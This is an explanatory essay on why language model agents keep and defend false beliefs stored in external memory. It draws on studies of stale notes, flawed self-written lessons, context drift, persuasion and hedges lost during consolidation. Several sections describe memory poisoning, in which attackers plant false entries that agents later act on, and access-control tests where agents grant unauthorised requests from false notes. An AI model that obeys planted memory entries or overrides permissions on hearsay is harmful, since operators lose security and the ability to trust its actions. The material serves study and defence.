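# Why language model agents defend false memories with unchanged confidence

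## What is a contaminated belief, and where does an agent keep it?

A language model agent is a computer system in which a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, works through a task over many steps. It calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, and it usually keeps notes so that it can still use on Thursday what it learned on Monday. The agent answers from whatever information it has at the time. If some of that information is false, the agent can use it just as it would use true information, and can give reasons for it when asked.

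Suppose a small company has a language model assistant look after its servers. The assistant's notes include the line "backups run nightly", which is true: a job copies the company's files every night at two. Then someone changes the line to "backups run weekly". It could be an attacker, a colleague who mixed up two servers, or the assistant itself while tidying its files. The job still runs every night. The next morning an employee asks how often backups run and whether that is often enough. The assistant answers that they run weekly and gives sensible reasons for the policy: the files change slowly, weekly copies save storage, and fewer copies are easier to check. A day earlier it would have explained, just as well, that nightly copies limit any loss to one day's work. Nothing in the new answer shows that the note has changed.

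The weekly schedule is now a contaminated belief, meaning a false belief that came in through error, staleness, persuasion or tampering, and that the agent treats like any other. A note can become stale without being edited. If the company had really moved to weekly backups and left the note alone, "nightly" would be the contaminated belief. Someone therefore has to check the server to find out whether the note is contaminated, because its text alone can't show this.

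### Weights, prompt and external memory

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and artificial agents, sorts the memory of language models by location: in the model's parameters, in its context window, or in storage outside the model.

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store general knowledge. In this case, that includes what a backup is, how often firms tend to run them, and the usual arguments for a weekly schedule. The weights normally stay fixed while the agent works, and changing them takes further training or a direct edit. How far such a change affects related reasoning (its belief depth) is a separate question. The weights will rarely contain one company's backup schedule, because the training text is unlikely to mention it.

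The context window holds the current prompt, which is all the text the model receives for one answer: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, the output of tools, and any notes the system has added. This text is short-lived. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, each session begins with a fresh context window, so a correction that a user types into the chat is lost when the session ends unless something saves it.

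The system can write the belief down in external memory, which is text stored outside the model and put back into the prompt in later steps or sessions. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a service in which this memory is a collection of text files that the agent reads and writes with its ordinary file tools. People can also edit the files, by hand or by program, and the documentation gives "correcting bad memories" as one purpose of doing so, so changing "nightly" to "weekly" would technically be an ordinary use of the product.

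The simplest way to connect the three fits in two lines, which Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, give for chat assistants with long-term memory:

$$p = [M \parallel q], \qquad y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$$

Here $M$ is the set of stored statements about the user, $q$ is the new question, and $p$ is the prompt that results from joining them. The model $f$ with weights $\theta$ then produces an answer $y$ by sampling. External memory can affect the answer only through the prompt. In the prompt, "backups run weekly" is a few words among many, and the prompt shows where they came from only if somebody stored that information too. A claim's provenance is the record of where it came from and how the system obtained it.

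This division is slightly too simple. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also includes a latent form of memory, which keeps a model's internal numerical states instead of readable text. Beliefs can also move between stores. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) proposes using external notes as a quick, editable buffer and periodically training their content into the weights. A false belief about backups would then be in the weights as well as the notes, and correcting the file would not remove it from the weights.

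### One note from writing to answer

Hu and colleagues describe the life of a memory through three operations, formation, evolution and retrieval. The backup note passes through all three.

Formation selects what may be useful later from the agent's recent experience. On the day the company sets up the server, an employee mentions in a long conversation that the copy job starts at two every night. The system extracts "backups run nightly" and stores that instead of the whole conversation. According to *RecMem* (2026), a paper on memory for long-running agents, most existing systems turn conversations into summaries, single facts or the nodes of a graph. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Belief Memory* that an entry typically holds one definite conclusion even when the observation allowed several. In their example, an online service times out a few times and the agent stores that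 the service failed, though it may only have been limiting requests temporarily.

Evolution covers what happens to entries afterwards, when the system merges duplicates, settles conflicts and discards entries. Rewriting conversations into short stored facts or summaries is more commonly called consolidation, and it often runs in the background. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that reads an existing store together with up to 100 past sessions and writes a new store, in which the latest value replaces stale or contradicted entries. ChatGPT has a similar process. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a stored line about an upcoming July trip to Singapore, which the system rewrites in the past tense once the trip is over. Preferring the latest value is clearly right for the trip, but it could do harm in the server example. If the store holds "nightly" from March and a mistaken "weekly"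 from May, a rule that goes by date alone will keep the mistake.

Consolidation can also drop the hedge from a remark, and it can produce derived memories, which are conclusions the system inferred from other entries. From "backups run nightly" and "staff save all their work on the server", it might infer "a disk failure destroys at most one day's work", even though nobody at the company said this. The memory's design determines whether the new entry keeps a link to the two it came from.

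Retrieval brings notes back. Some systems search for entries that resemble the question, and others load everything at the start. Hu and colleagues write the step that follows as

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, \mathcal{Q})$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action at time $t$ (an answer counts as an action), $o_t$ is what it currently observes, $m_t$ is what it has just retrieved, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the task, and $\pi$ is the rule by which the model turns these into an action. Yesterday's version of the note isn't a separate item in the brackets. It could only get in as part of the observation or of the retrieved text. Anthropic's memory service does keep earlier versions, for at least 30 days, but a normal read returns the latest one, and seeing the history takes a different request.

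The cycle then repeats, because the conversation in which the assistant defended weekly backups is itself new experience from which it can form memories. Liao and colleagues call one form of this "self-reinforcing error", in which an agent that has stored "the service failed" stops calling the service and so never sees it work. Similarly, an assistant with "weekly" in its notes has little reason to look for last night's copy.

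### What counts as a belief

A definition of an assistant's "beliefs" should be usable without first settling what goes on inside the machine. A long tradition in philosophy defines belief by behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) summarises the dispositional view that believing a proposition P is, most generally, "being disposed to act as though P is the case". That includes agreeing with P when someone states it, showing surprise when P turns out false, and relying on P in one's plans. An assistant's belief is therefore a proposition that it treats as true in its answers and actions. The assistant believes that backups run weekly if it says so when asked, warns an employee who has lost a file that the last copy may be six days old, and puts off a risky update until just after the weekly copy. A line in a file that no search ever retrieves is not a belief by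 this test, however plainly it is worded.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this into something measurable. They treat a belief about a yes-or-no question as a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1. Then they put 16 differently framed requests about the same case to the model, some for a probability and some for a decision. For a decision $a_j$ between two options they assume

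$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants for each request. In words: the stronger the belief, the likelier the choice that suits it. If a $z$ inferred from some of the responses predicts the others, the word "belief" helps an observer to foresee what the model will do. If the responses have no such common core, the word does no work.

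They also distinguish the model, meaning the weights, from an instance, meaning the weights together with a particular text in the context window. In the backup case, the same weights may be serving thousands of other companies with no belief about this server. The belief that backups run weekly belongs to the agent, which is the model with its prompt and notes, and a person can change that belief without changing the model.

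None of this shows that a language model believes anything in the human sense. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still refuse to call the hidden number a belief. Representational theories of belief require an internal state with the right content and the right role in thinking, and good predictions from outside don't establish that there is one. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the worry that a model might represent the world and still have no beliefs, since a belief is held to a standard of truth and is defective if false. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, is more concerned with how people use the word. In his view, the word applies most naturally to creatures that can go and look, and a simple chatbot can't walk over to see whether a pot is full of water. He thinks the need for caution lessens as a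 system gains senses and tools. An assistant that can open the backup log has some of this ability, though it may not open the log before answering. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves the matter open. The word "belief" is just as suitable if it is used only in the behavioural sense.

### Undetected replacement and persistence after correction

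Two things can go wrong with the backup note, and people easily run them together.

Undetected replacement means that one belief takes the place of another and the agent defends the new one without noticing the change. If the employee asks on the morning after the edit whether the policy has changed lately, the assistant may well reply that backups have always been weekly. The new belief need not be false. If an administrator finds the bad line on Thursday and restores "nightly", the assistant can argue for nightly backups as readily as it argued for weekly ones, again without mentioning a change, so a correction may itself be an undetected replacement. People who read only the conversations are not much better able to tell what happened. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulated debates, notes that when an agent shifts its position, the transcript alone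 doesn't show whether evidence moved it or only a different prompt or set of retrieved notes.

Persistence after correction means that a false belief, or a conclusion drawn from it, keeps affecting answers after someone has corrected or deleted its source. Between the edit and Thursday, the assistant stored two more lines: "a disk failure can cost up to seven days' work" and "advise clients to keep their own copies of the week's orders". The administrator corrects the original note but not these two lines, probably without knowing that they exist. On Friday the assistant correctly tells anyone who asks that backups run nightly, so a check of that fact would find nothing wrong. But it also tells a client to keep a week of orders on paper.

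Notes in external memory are sentences, and a comparison the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes for theories of the human mind fits them well. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else on the map, but changing a sentence about how far the mountain is from the river leaves every other sentence as it was until somebody works out the consequences.

The false claim itself can also survive in a second copy. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from past chats, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat doesn't automatically delete a memory saved from it. Deleting the memory also leaves any mentions in old chats. To get rid of the information, users have to remove the saved memory and any chats, files or connected apps that contain it.

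Either failure can occur alone. If an agent announced every edit to its notes, no note could be replaced undetected, but the agent could still keep the seven-day figure. An agent that stored a single note and never inferred anything from it would have no derived memories to clean up, but anyone with access could still swap the note unseen. An agent needs some access to its own past to notice a swap, and a record of which conclusions rest on which notes to clean up after a correction.

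### Three senses of confidence

To say that the assistant is "as confident as before" can mean three things.

Stated confidence is how much certainty an answer conveys. It can be explicit, as in "Backups definitely run weekly" or "I'm 95 per cent sure", or implied by a sentence without a hedge.

The probability of the words is a quantity inside the model. As Shanahan explains, a language model in the strict sense takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. A chat system draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $w_1 \dots w_n$ to the prompt $p$ is therefore a product:

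$$P(w_1 \dots w_n \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid p, w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

The probability that a model will produce a certain wording is different from the probability that the claim is true, for example that backups run weekly. Adding words can only lower the wording's probability or leave it the same, and paraphrases of the same claim split the probability between them. The wording's probability also depends on the prompt, including the edited note.

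Consistency across repeated answers is the share of answers that agree when someone asks the same question many times. The answers can differ because the system samples its words. Suppose that, with the edited note in the prompt, the model gives "Weekly" a probability of 0.60, "Once a week" 0.35 and "Nightly" 0.05, and that the system samples at these rates. An answer of "Weekly" then has a word probability of 0.60, but about 19 answers in 20 will agree that the schedule is weekly. Each answer, including the occasional "Nightly", sounds completely sure.

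Any of the three is well calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. If an assistant states 95 per cent confidence in each of a hundred claims about the company's servers and ninety-five of them are true, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the claim about weekly backups may still be one of the five that are false.

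## How does a false belief enter an agent and come to be worded as fact?

In the backup example, somebody may have changed a word in a file. False beliefs can also enter through the agent's ordinary work. A remark can be true when someone makes it and become outdated later, or the agent can draw the wrong lesson from its own experience. Reading a long document can gradually shift the agent's answers, another party can persuade it to give up a correct view, and an attacker can plant a falsehood on purpose. The memory system may then drop the words that marked the claim as doubtful.

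### Remarks that were once true

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested stale notes with an agent that controls access to a company's resources. Each person has one of four clearance levels (viewer, editor, admin and owner, from lowest to highest). The agent grants each request, denies it, or escalates it if it can't reliably tell the person's clearance. Alice, a fictional employee, is only a viewer, but early in each session somebody says in passing that she has become an admin, and the conversation moves on. Kwon fed the sessions to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to turn conversation into short stored facts. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then decided on Alice's requests with those facts in its prompt.

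In some sessions, the memory system received a later message that Alice had lost her admin rights. Both mem0 and LangMem then stored the lower clearance, and the agent wrongly granted none of the 16 requests. In the other sessions, Alice had also lost her rights, but no record of the change reached the memory system. Both products kept the promotion as a plain statement every time, and the agent wrongly granted 69 per cent of requests with mem0 and 75 per cent with LangMem. One mem0 entry, "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", gives a date but doesn't show whether anyone has checked her status since.

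So the products handled the corrections they received properly, and the trouble came from corrections made elsewhere. The experiment is small, with four constructed sessions per condition and one model making the decisions. It shows that a stale remark can lead to wrong decisions this way, but doesn't measure how often that happens in real companies.

Often nobody states the correction. If an employee tells the server assistant that the company has replaced its server, the note about the nightly copy job becomes doubtful, even though the employee never mentioned backups. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios involving outdated memories, with conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. The models struggled to recognise when a change in one part of a user's life should invalidate related memories, and they often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's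 question took it for granted.

### Lessons from the agent's own experience

Some agents write themselves a lesson after each task and read it before the next one. If the outcome was partly luck, the lesson can be wrong even though everything the agent observed was real. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) isolated this effect with 256 invented office routines, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each routine had two interchangeable tools, and a log showed that one had worked in 80 to 93 per cent of its past runs and the other in only 50 to 70 per cent. In the most relevant scripted run, the agent chose the better tool, but it failed because of a temporary fault. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory method. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the last result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next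 run.

The models chose the worse tool in 11.6 per cent of runs when they saw the lesson and in 0.4 per cent when they saw an irrelevant note instead. Both groups had the full log, so the lesson misled models that had the evidence against it.

Some of those choices are defensible, because a tool that has just failed may still be broken. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent of each other, which ruled this out. With that statement, the lesson had an effect of about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 when the logs left this unspecified. The smaller figure is the better measure of error. The effect also varied widely among the 11 models, all recent as of October 2026. Six, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, were influenced by the earlier bad luck, and the effect reached 35 points in one of them. For the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1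 Sol, Nakayashiki could rule out an effect of 10 points or more.

The instructions for writing memories seem to be part of the problem. ReasoningBank has a separate instruction to write recovery procedures after failures, which encourages the model to find something to fix. When Nakayashiki used the same instruction for successes and failures, and let the model write that nothing needed to change, choices of the worse tool fell to 3.1 per cent.

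Older models could make much worse errors. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of a GPT-3.5 agent doing simulated household tasks, and picked out 16 tasks in which it kept writing nearly the same reflection after each failure. None of the 121 reflections named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but it wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, even though every attempt began with the correct instructions. GPT-4o mini always named the right object in the same tasks, so newer models probably no longer make errors this extreme. When the researchers wiped the GPT-3.5 agent's memory, it solved two of the tasks at the first attempt instead of needing seven or eight, but it still failed the other 14, so the false notes weren't always what held it back.

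Milder cases continue, such as the false building rule that a game-playing agent wrote into its own notes in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), or a preference that an assistant infers but its user never expressed. A wrong lesson can also prevent its own correction, as with the agent that stored "the service failed" and stopped calling the service. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the damage grows the longer the agent runs, because one wrong reflection may influence thousands of decisions over several weeks.

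### Drift over a long context

An agent's answers can also change as it works, even when its notes contain no false entry. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models 51 survey questions on political issues such as gun control and single-use plastics. The models then read up to 80,000 words of political writing and answered the same questions again. Their answers moved towards the political views in the text. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4 per cent, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, changed 6.7 per cent.

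The models changed their answers less when they searched the web and wrote a report themselves. GPT-5 changed the fewest, at 1.7 per cent, and Grok 4 the most, at 10.8 per cent. Geng and colleagues think this is because research agents collect short excerpts and rarely read a whole book. They also gave the models practical tasks where their choice implied an opinion, such as whether to pick plastic cutlery. After GPT-5 did research, its choices on these tasks shifted in 9.9 per cent of cases, compared with 1.7 per cent for its stated opinions.

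To find out which sentences caused the shifts, the researchers blanked out those closest in meaning to each question. Some shifts grew and others shrank. Grok 4's shift after reading conservative texts was 90 per cent both with the full text and without the 100 most relevant sentences. (This smaller test used ten questions, so the figure isn't comparable with the 27.2 per cent.) Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than particular facts in it, though they haven't identified the mechanism. If they are right, there may be no single sentence that an operator can find and delete after this kind of drift.

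Length alone seems to matter much less. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models judge code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier verdicts shifted the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and 50 of them had no more effect than five. The shift was about twice as large for items on which a model was already undecided as for the rest. In the first study, more reading sometimes produced a bigger shift. With conservative texts the effect generally grew between 5,000 and 80,000 tokens, though with progressive texts it appeared early or not at all. The studies may differ because the books in the first argued for a political outlook that bore on the questions, while Temkit's earlier verdicts concerned other items.

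Both studies deal with opinions and judgements. Neither shows that a long context would change an agent's belief about a fact it could look up, such as the backup schedule.

### Persuasion and planting

Direct argument has a larger effect. Geng and colleagues also had pairs of models discuss moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its position in 54.7 per cent of open debates and in 72.7 per cent of conversations where the other model relied on supplying information. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 24.9 and 27.2 per cent. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose safety requests that one model would accept and the other refuse. Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The researchers took all their measurements immediately after the conversation,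 so the study doesn't show how long the changes last.

Persuasion can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a false one. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-4o mini starts with the right answer and abandons it over several turns of argument. The researchers then asked the original question again to confirm that the answer had changed.

It is less clear whether a persuaded agent works differently afterward. In *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their stance on a controversial claim, gave them a one-sentence argument for the other side, and had them restate the stance in their own words. The agents then wrote code or did web research on an unrelated subject.

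In a separate test of how long a new stance lasts, GPT-4.1 nano changed its stance and kept the new one through eight unrelated questions in 63 to 69 per cent of trials, depending on the type of argument. It did the same in 52 per cent of trials with no argument, so much of the change evidently came from the small model's instability. Persuasion had even less effect on later work. In all three small models tested, persuaded and unpersuaded runs showed no reliable overall difference in coding or web research.

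In a second experiment, Jeong and colleagues left out the persuasion and wrote the belief into the same message as the research task. Agents with the belief in their instructions ran 26.9 per cent fewer searches than agents with a neutral instruction (3.2 on average, against 4.3) and visited 16.9 per cent fewer different pages. Agents told that they disbelieved the claim searched about as much as the neutral ones, which makes the result harder to interpret. The agents in this experiment received the belief much as they would receive a note from external memory. This suggests that talking an agent into a falsehood does more harm if the agent saves the conclusion as a note.

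Attackers also try to plant such a note directly. A security specialist quoted in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) explains that an attacker plants a false fact once, and the assistant may act on it weeks later in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports that models managing their own memory stored between 6.5 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 97 per cent (GPT-5.4) of false entries meant to influence an agent's actions. Once a related task had brought such an entry back, agents acted on it in 60 to 89 per cent of tests.

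### How a remark becomes a record

Kwon also examined how memory products store a casual remark that Alice had become an admin. The remark came in five versions, including "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" and one that mentioned the news between a comment about a broken coffee machine and a goodbye. mem0 and LangMem turned all five into firm, free-standing statements that Alice was an admin. A third store saved every message word for word.

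The remarks Kwon calls hedged are casual rather than quite hedged, since none contains "probably" or "I think". The automatic test for a rewritten claim looked for words that point to a speaker, such as "said" or "noted". The word-for-word store was bound to pass because it puts "user:" in front of every message. The result of 100 per cent against zero therefore shows that the products leave out who made a claim, but it is weaker evidence that they leave out the speaker's doubt.

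In a smaller test of explicit hedges, Kwon tried 12 names in Zep, a product that stores facts as a graph and updates them when they change. Zep never stored "probably an admin" as unhedged fact, but it stored "rumor has it" claims that way in 11 of 12 cases. It also kept the original message, so the hedge could in principle still be recovered.

In the best independent check, *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same claim came from the user in one conversation and, in the other, from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. They ran the pairs through seven methods of writing memories, each with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some stored entries presented a claim as more authoritative than its source justified. On average, this happened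 in 17.8 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent in Kwon's test.

The low average partly reflects forgetting, because the systems kept only 26 per cent of the claims from such sources. They promoted roughly two in three of the claims they kept. When Zhan and colleagues required a basic version of the memory writer to keep the claim, promotions rose to 55.8 per cent. When they also required it to preserve who had said it, how certain they were and whether the user had endorsed it, promotions fell to 9.9 per cent, and the writer kept just as many claims. So the writer can preserve these details during consolidation when instructed to.

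Memory systems tend to drop hedges because their job is to shorten text, and a hedge seldom helps to answer a later question. The same tendency appears outside memory products. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to lose conversational hedges and gained too few formal ones to make up for it. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) reports that 55 per cent of memory entries drawn from conversational hearsay no longer showed how well established the claim was, against 7 per cent of those drawn from business email. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), qualifications drifted as the system repeatedly consolidated its memories, so a hedge that survives the first rewriting may disappear in a later one.

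In the same follow-up, Kwon tried writing the certainty as a labelled field ("CERTAINTY: unverified") instead of an aside in brackets. A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 words, or even 12. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the certainty in 30.3 per cent of cases when it was a field and 14.4 per cent when it was an aside. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1 and 40.8 per cent. Making the aside longer didn't help. The labelled field was clearly better, but with so few words allowed, Haiku still lost the certainty, or the whole claim, in more than two-thirds of cases.

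Once a wrong value is in memory, it tends to stay. *MemDoctor* (2026) deliberately put errors into one model's memory and tracked them. At the end of the conversation, 80 per cent of the distorted records remained, and 97 per cent of the wrong answers cited a distorted record.

### What firm wording does to the agent's decisions

To separate the effect of wording from that of the memory products, Kwon put notes about Alice directly into the prompts of five models. The notes all made the same false claim in different words. The table gives the share of requests that each model wrongly granted.

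| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, attributed to a user | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, falsely attributed to the "system of record" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, with "probably" added | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
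| The same, passed on as a rumour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The 0.81 repeats across models because it is the share of requests on the list that an admin may have and a viewer may not. Any model that takes the note as true will grant that share, and with a different list the firm wording would have given a different number. Comparing the rows is more informative. When the note said "probably", the same models granted far fewer of the same requests, with shares between 0.00 and 0.40.

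Naming a source made little difference, except that Haiku became more careful when the claim came from a user. A false reference to the system of record worked exactly as well as a bare statement. So a memory store that preserves hedges can protect against honest hearsay, but an attacker can get around this by stating the false claim without hedges.

Kwon tested whether the models were just inclined to grant requests by reversing the case, so that Alice really was an admin and the note falsely called her a viewer. Three models denied her legitimate requests every time. When the note included "probably", two of the three escalated instead. In a second task, approving expenses against an inflated budget figure, the source again made no difference, but hedges worked less well. "Probably" cut Sonnet's rate of wrong approvals only from 0.38 to 0.33.

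Hedges also differ in strength. Four of the five models granted requests as often when a statement was hedged with "reportedly" as when it had no hedge. Kwon read the models' written reasons for these grants. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the hedge in their 19 grants each and treated Alice as an admin. Sonnet noted the weak evidence in 18 of its 19 grants but granted the requests anyway. GPT-5.4, a newer and stronger model, almost always did not grant requests based on hearsay, so some of this problem may fade as models improve.

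Keeping the original words is therefore only a partial remedy. With the word-for-word store, Sonnet escalated and made no wrong grants, but the other four models granted as much as they had with mem0. This isn't surprising, since the remarks contained no explicit doubt. Kwon had more success instructing the memory writer to keep any hedge it found. This reduced the rate of wrong grants for hedged hearsay from 0.45 to 0.10 and left confident statements firm enough for the agent to act on.

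### Warnings and second sources

Operators could also leave the note as it is and add a warning. Kwon tried an "unverified" label next to the stored clearance. The rate of wrong grants fell from 0.77 to 0.18 with Sonnet and to 0.33 with Haiku, but only to 0.71 with Llama, and it didn't fall at all with GPT-4o mini or Qwen. When the note was correct, the label led Haiku to escalate 74 per cent of requests that it should have decided itself.

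When explicitly told to distrust the note and escalate, all five models stopped making wrong grants, but only because they escalated every request, including those for which the note was right. They had no other evidence about Alice's clearance, so they could not tell a correct note from a false one.

Labels helped much more in Zhan and colleagues' system, which recorded whether each entry came from the user, the assistant or a tool, and marked what the entry could authorise. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 per cent to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40 per cent. These labels probably worked better because they were tied to a rule about permitted actions, whereas "unverified" leaves the model to decide whether an entry is too doubtful to use. But such a label doesn't show whether a claim is true, so an entry based on a user's outdated statement still counts as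 authorised.

A second source did help Kwon's agents tell true notes from false ones. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer, and told them to check the note against it. They made no wrong grants, escalated nothing and still granted the legitimate requests. The warning was unnecessary, since agents with an ordinary firm note also followed the directory when the two conflicted.

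The directory was correct by design. The backup assistant's equivalent would be the server's log, which the copy job writes each night regardless of what is in the notes. A staff handbook would be a worse choice if someone had filled it in from the assistant's answers.

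## Can a model notice that its belief or its own words were changed?

People often fail to notice when someone swaps a choice they have just made, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) called choice blindness. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed volunteers pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in 3 of 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. According to a later paper, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, the volunteers missed 87 per cent of the swaps when they happened and still hadn't noticed 70 per cent by the end. Some gave reasons that fitted only the photograph they had rejected.

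The reasons people gave for swapped choices also resembled their reasons for real ones. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reviews comparisons that found no significant difference in certainty, detail or emotion. Whether the volunteers were wholly unaware of the swaps is less clear. Interviews afterwards convinced Johansson that they hadn't simply been afraid to say that something odd was going on, The Psychologist reports. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents pupil-size measurements as evidence that people register some swaps without reporting them.

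People also misremember what they used to think. Jarrett (2017), in *We’re surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, describes two studies in which the psychologists Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams asked more than two hundred students to rate, from 1 to 9, whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Several weeks later, the students read a text that argued for or against spanking, answered again, and tried to recall their first answer. Students whose text contradicted their opinion moved towards the text's position, and they remembered their first answer as closer to their new opinion than to the answer they had given. This error tended to be larger in students who had changed their opinion more, so they were probably inferring their old opinion from their present one. Wolfe and Williams chose a subject on which they expected moderate views, so the results may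 not apply to firmly held beliefs.

The server assistant would be in much the same position as these students if it had to work out yesterday's schedule from today's note. Unlike the students, though, a language model often has a copy of its first answer, because its earlier replies stay in the prompt for the rest of the conversation.

### Fifteen models credited with the wrong choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a version of the photograph experiment run on both people and models. Fifty online annotators each judged 20 pairs of AI answers, picking the better of two answers to the same message, a job that AI companies rely on for training. After four choices, the page that asked for a justification showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". The annotators missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.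 One annotator had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which describes Lucifer himself as a planet, and the annotator praised it for being specific and accurate.

A missed swap here is one the annotator didn't mention. Some justifications matched the answer the annotator had originally picked, even though the page showed the other one. Nine annotators who hadn't objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. The questionnaire may have led some of them to realize it in hindsight, but a few had probably noticed something at the time and carried on.

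Wu then gave 200 such pairs to fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini. Each model picked an answer and wrote a justification. The next message told the model that it had chosen the other answer ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that answer stronger. The model's real choice and its justification were still in the conversation. Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0 per cent.

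When a model accepts a swap, its response can look much like the human cases. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 chose answer B because B at least steered the discussion towards practical steps. When told that it had preferred A, the model praised A for staying focused and criticised B for a confusing tangent. This was the only one of the pilot's 100 swaps that the model didn't catch.

To find out how the models caught the swaps, Wu repeated the test with a shorter first reply, in which the model gave only its choice, such as "B", without a justification. DeepSeek-R1 now accepted the false statement in 51.7 per cent of cases, up from 1.5. The letter was still in the conversation, so R1 could have looked it up. If R1 had kept some lasting impression of which answer it preferred, the missing paragraph should have made little difference. The result suggests that R1 had been comparing the user's statement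 with the text of its own argument, and that a single letter was too little text for the comparison to work reliably. (R1 reasons at length before it answers, but Wu removed that reasoning in both versions of the test, so it can't explain the change.)

R1 is the most striking example, but it isn't typical. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models. Six caught nearly every swap with or without the justification, and one caught more without it. These results are evidence against any general claim that language models don't notice swapped choices. Most of the models did far better than the annotators, but the comparison is hardly fair because the models could see a record and the annotators couldn't. The models Wu tested are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

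A model that accepts a false account may still have noticed the error. In another condition, the user described the model's choice correctly, said the other answer was much better, and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the thirteen models for which this test ran properly, the median model gave in 91.4 per cent of the time. Models that give in this readily may sometimes accept a false account of their own choice for the same reason, and their replies would look the same as those of models that had not noticed.

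*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tests what happens when a model has no written record to check. The researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly, without writing it down. Asked later for their choice, the models gave answers spread across all ten. Every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so no run had a choice of its own to forget or change. When the researchers wrote a particular choice into the context and labelled it secret, the models gave it about 99.9 per cent of their answer probability. In a separate test, both models recovered the written choice in all 160 cases. The paper doesn't rule out that a model could hold a hidden choice in some other way.

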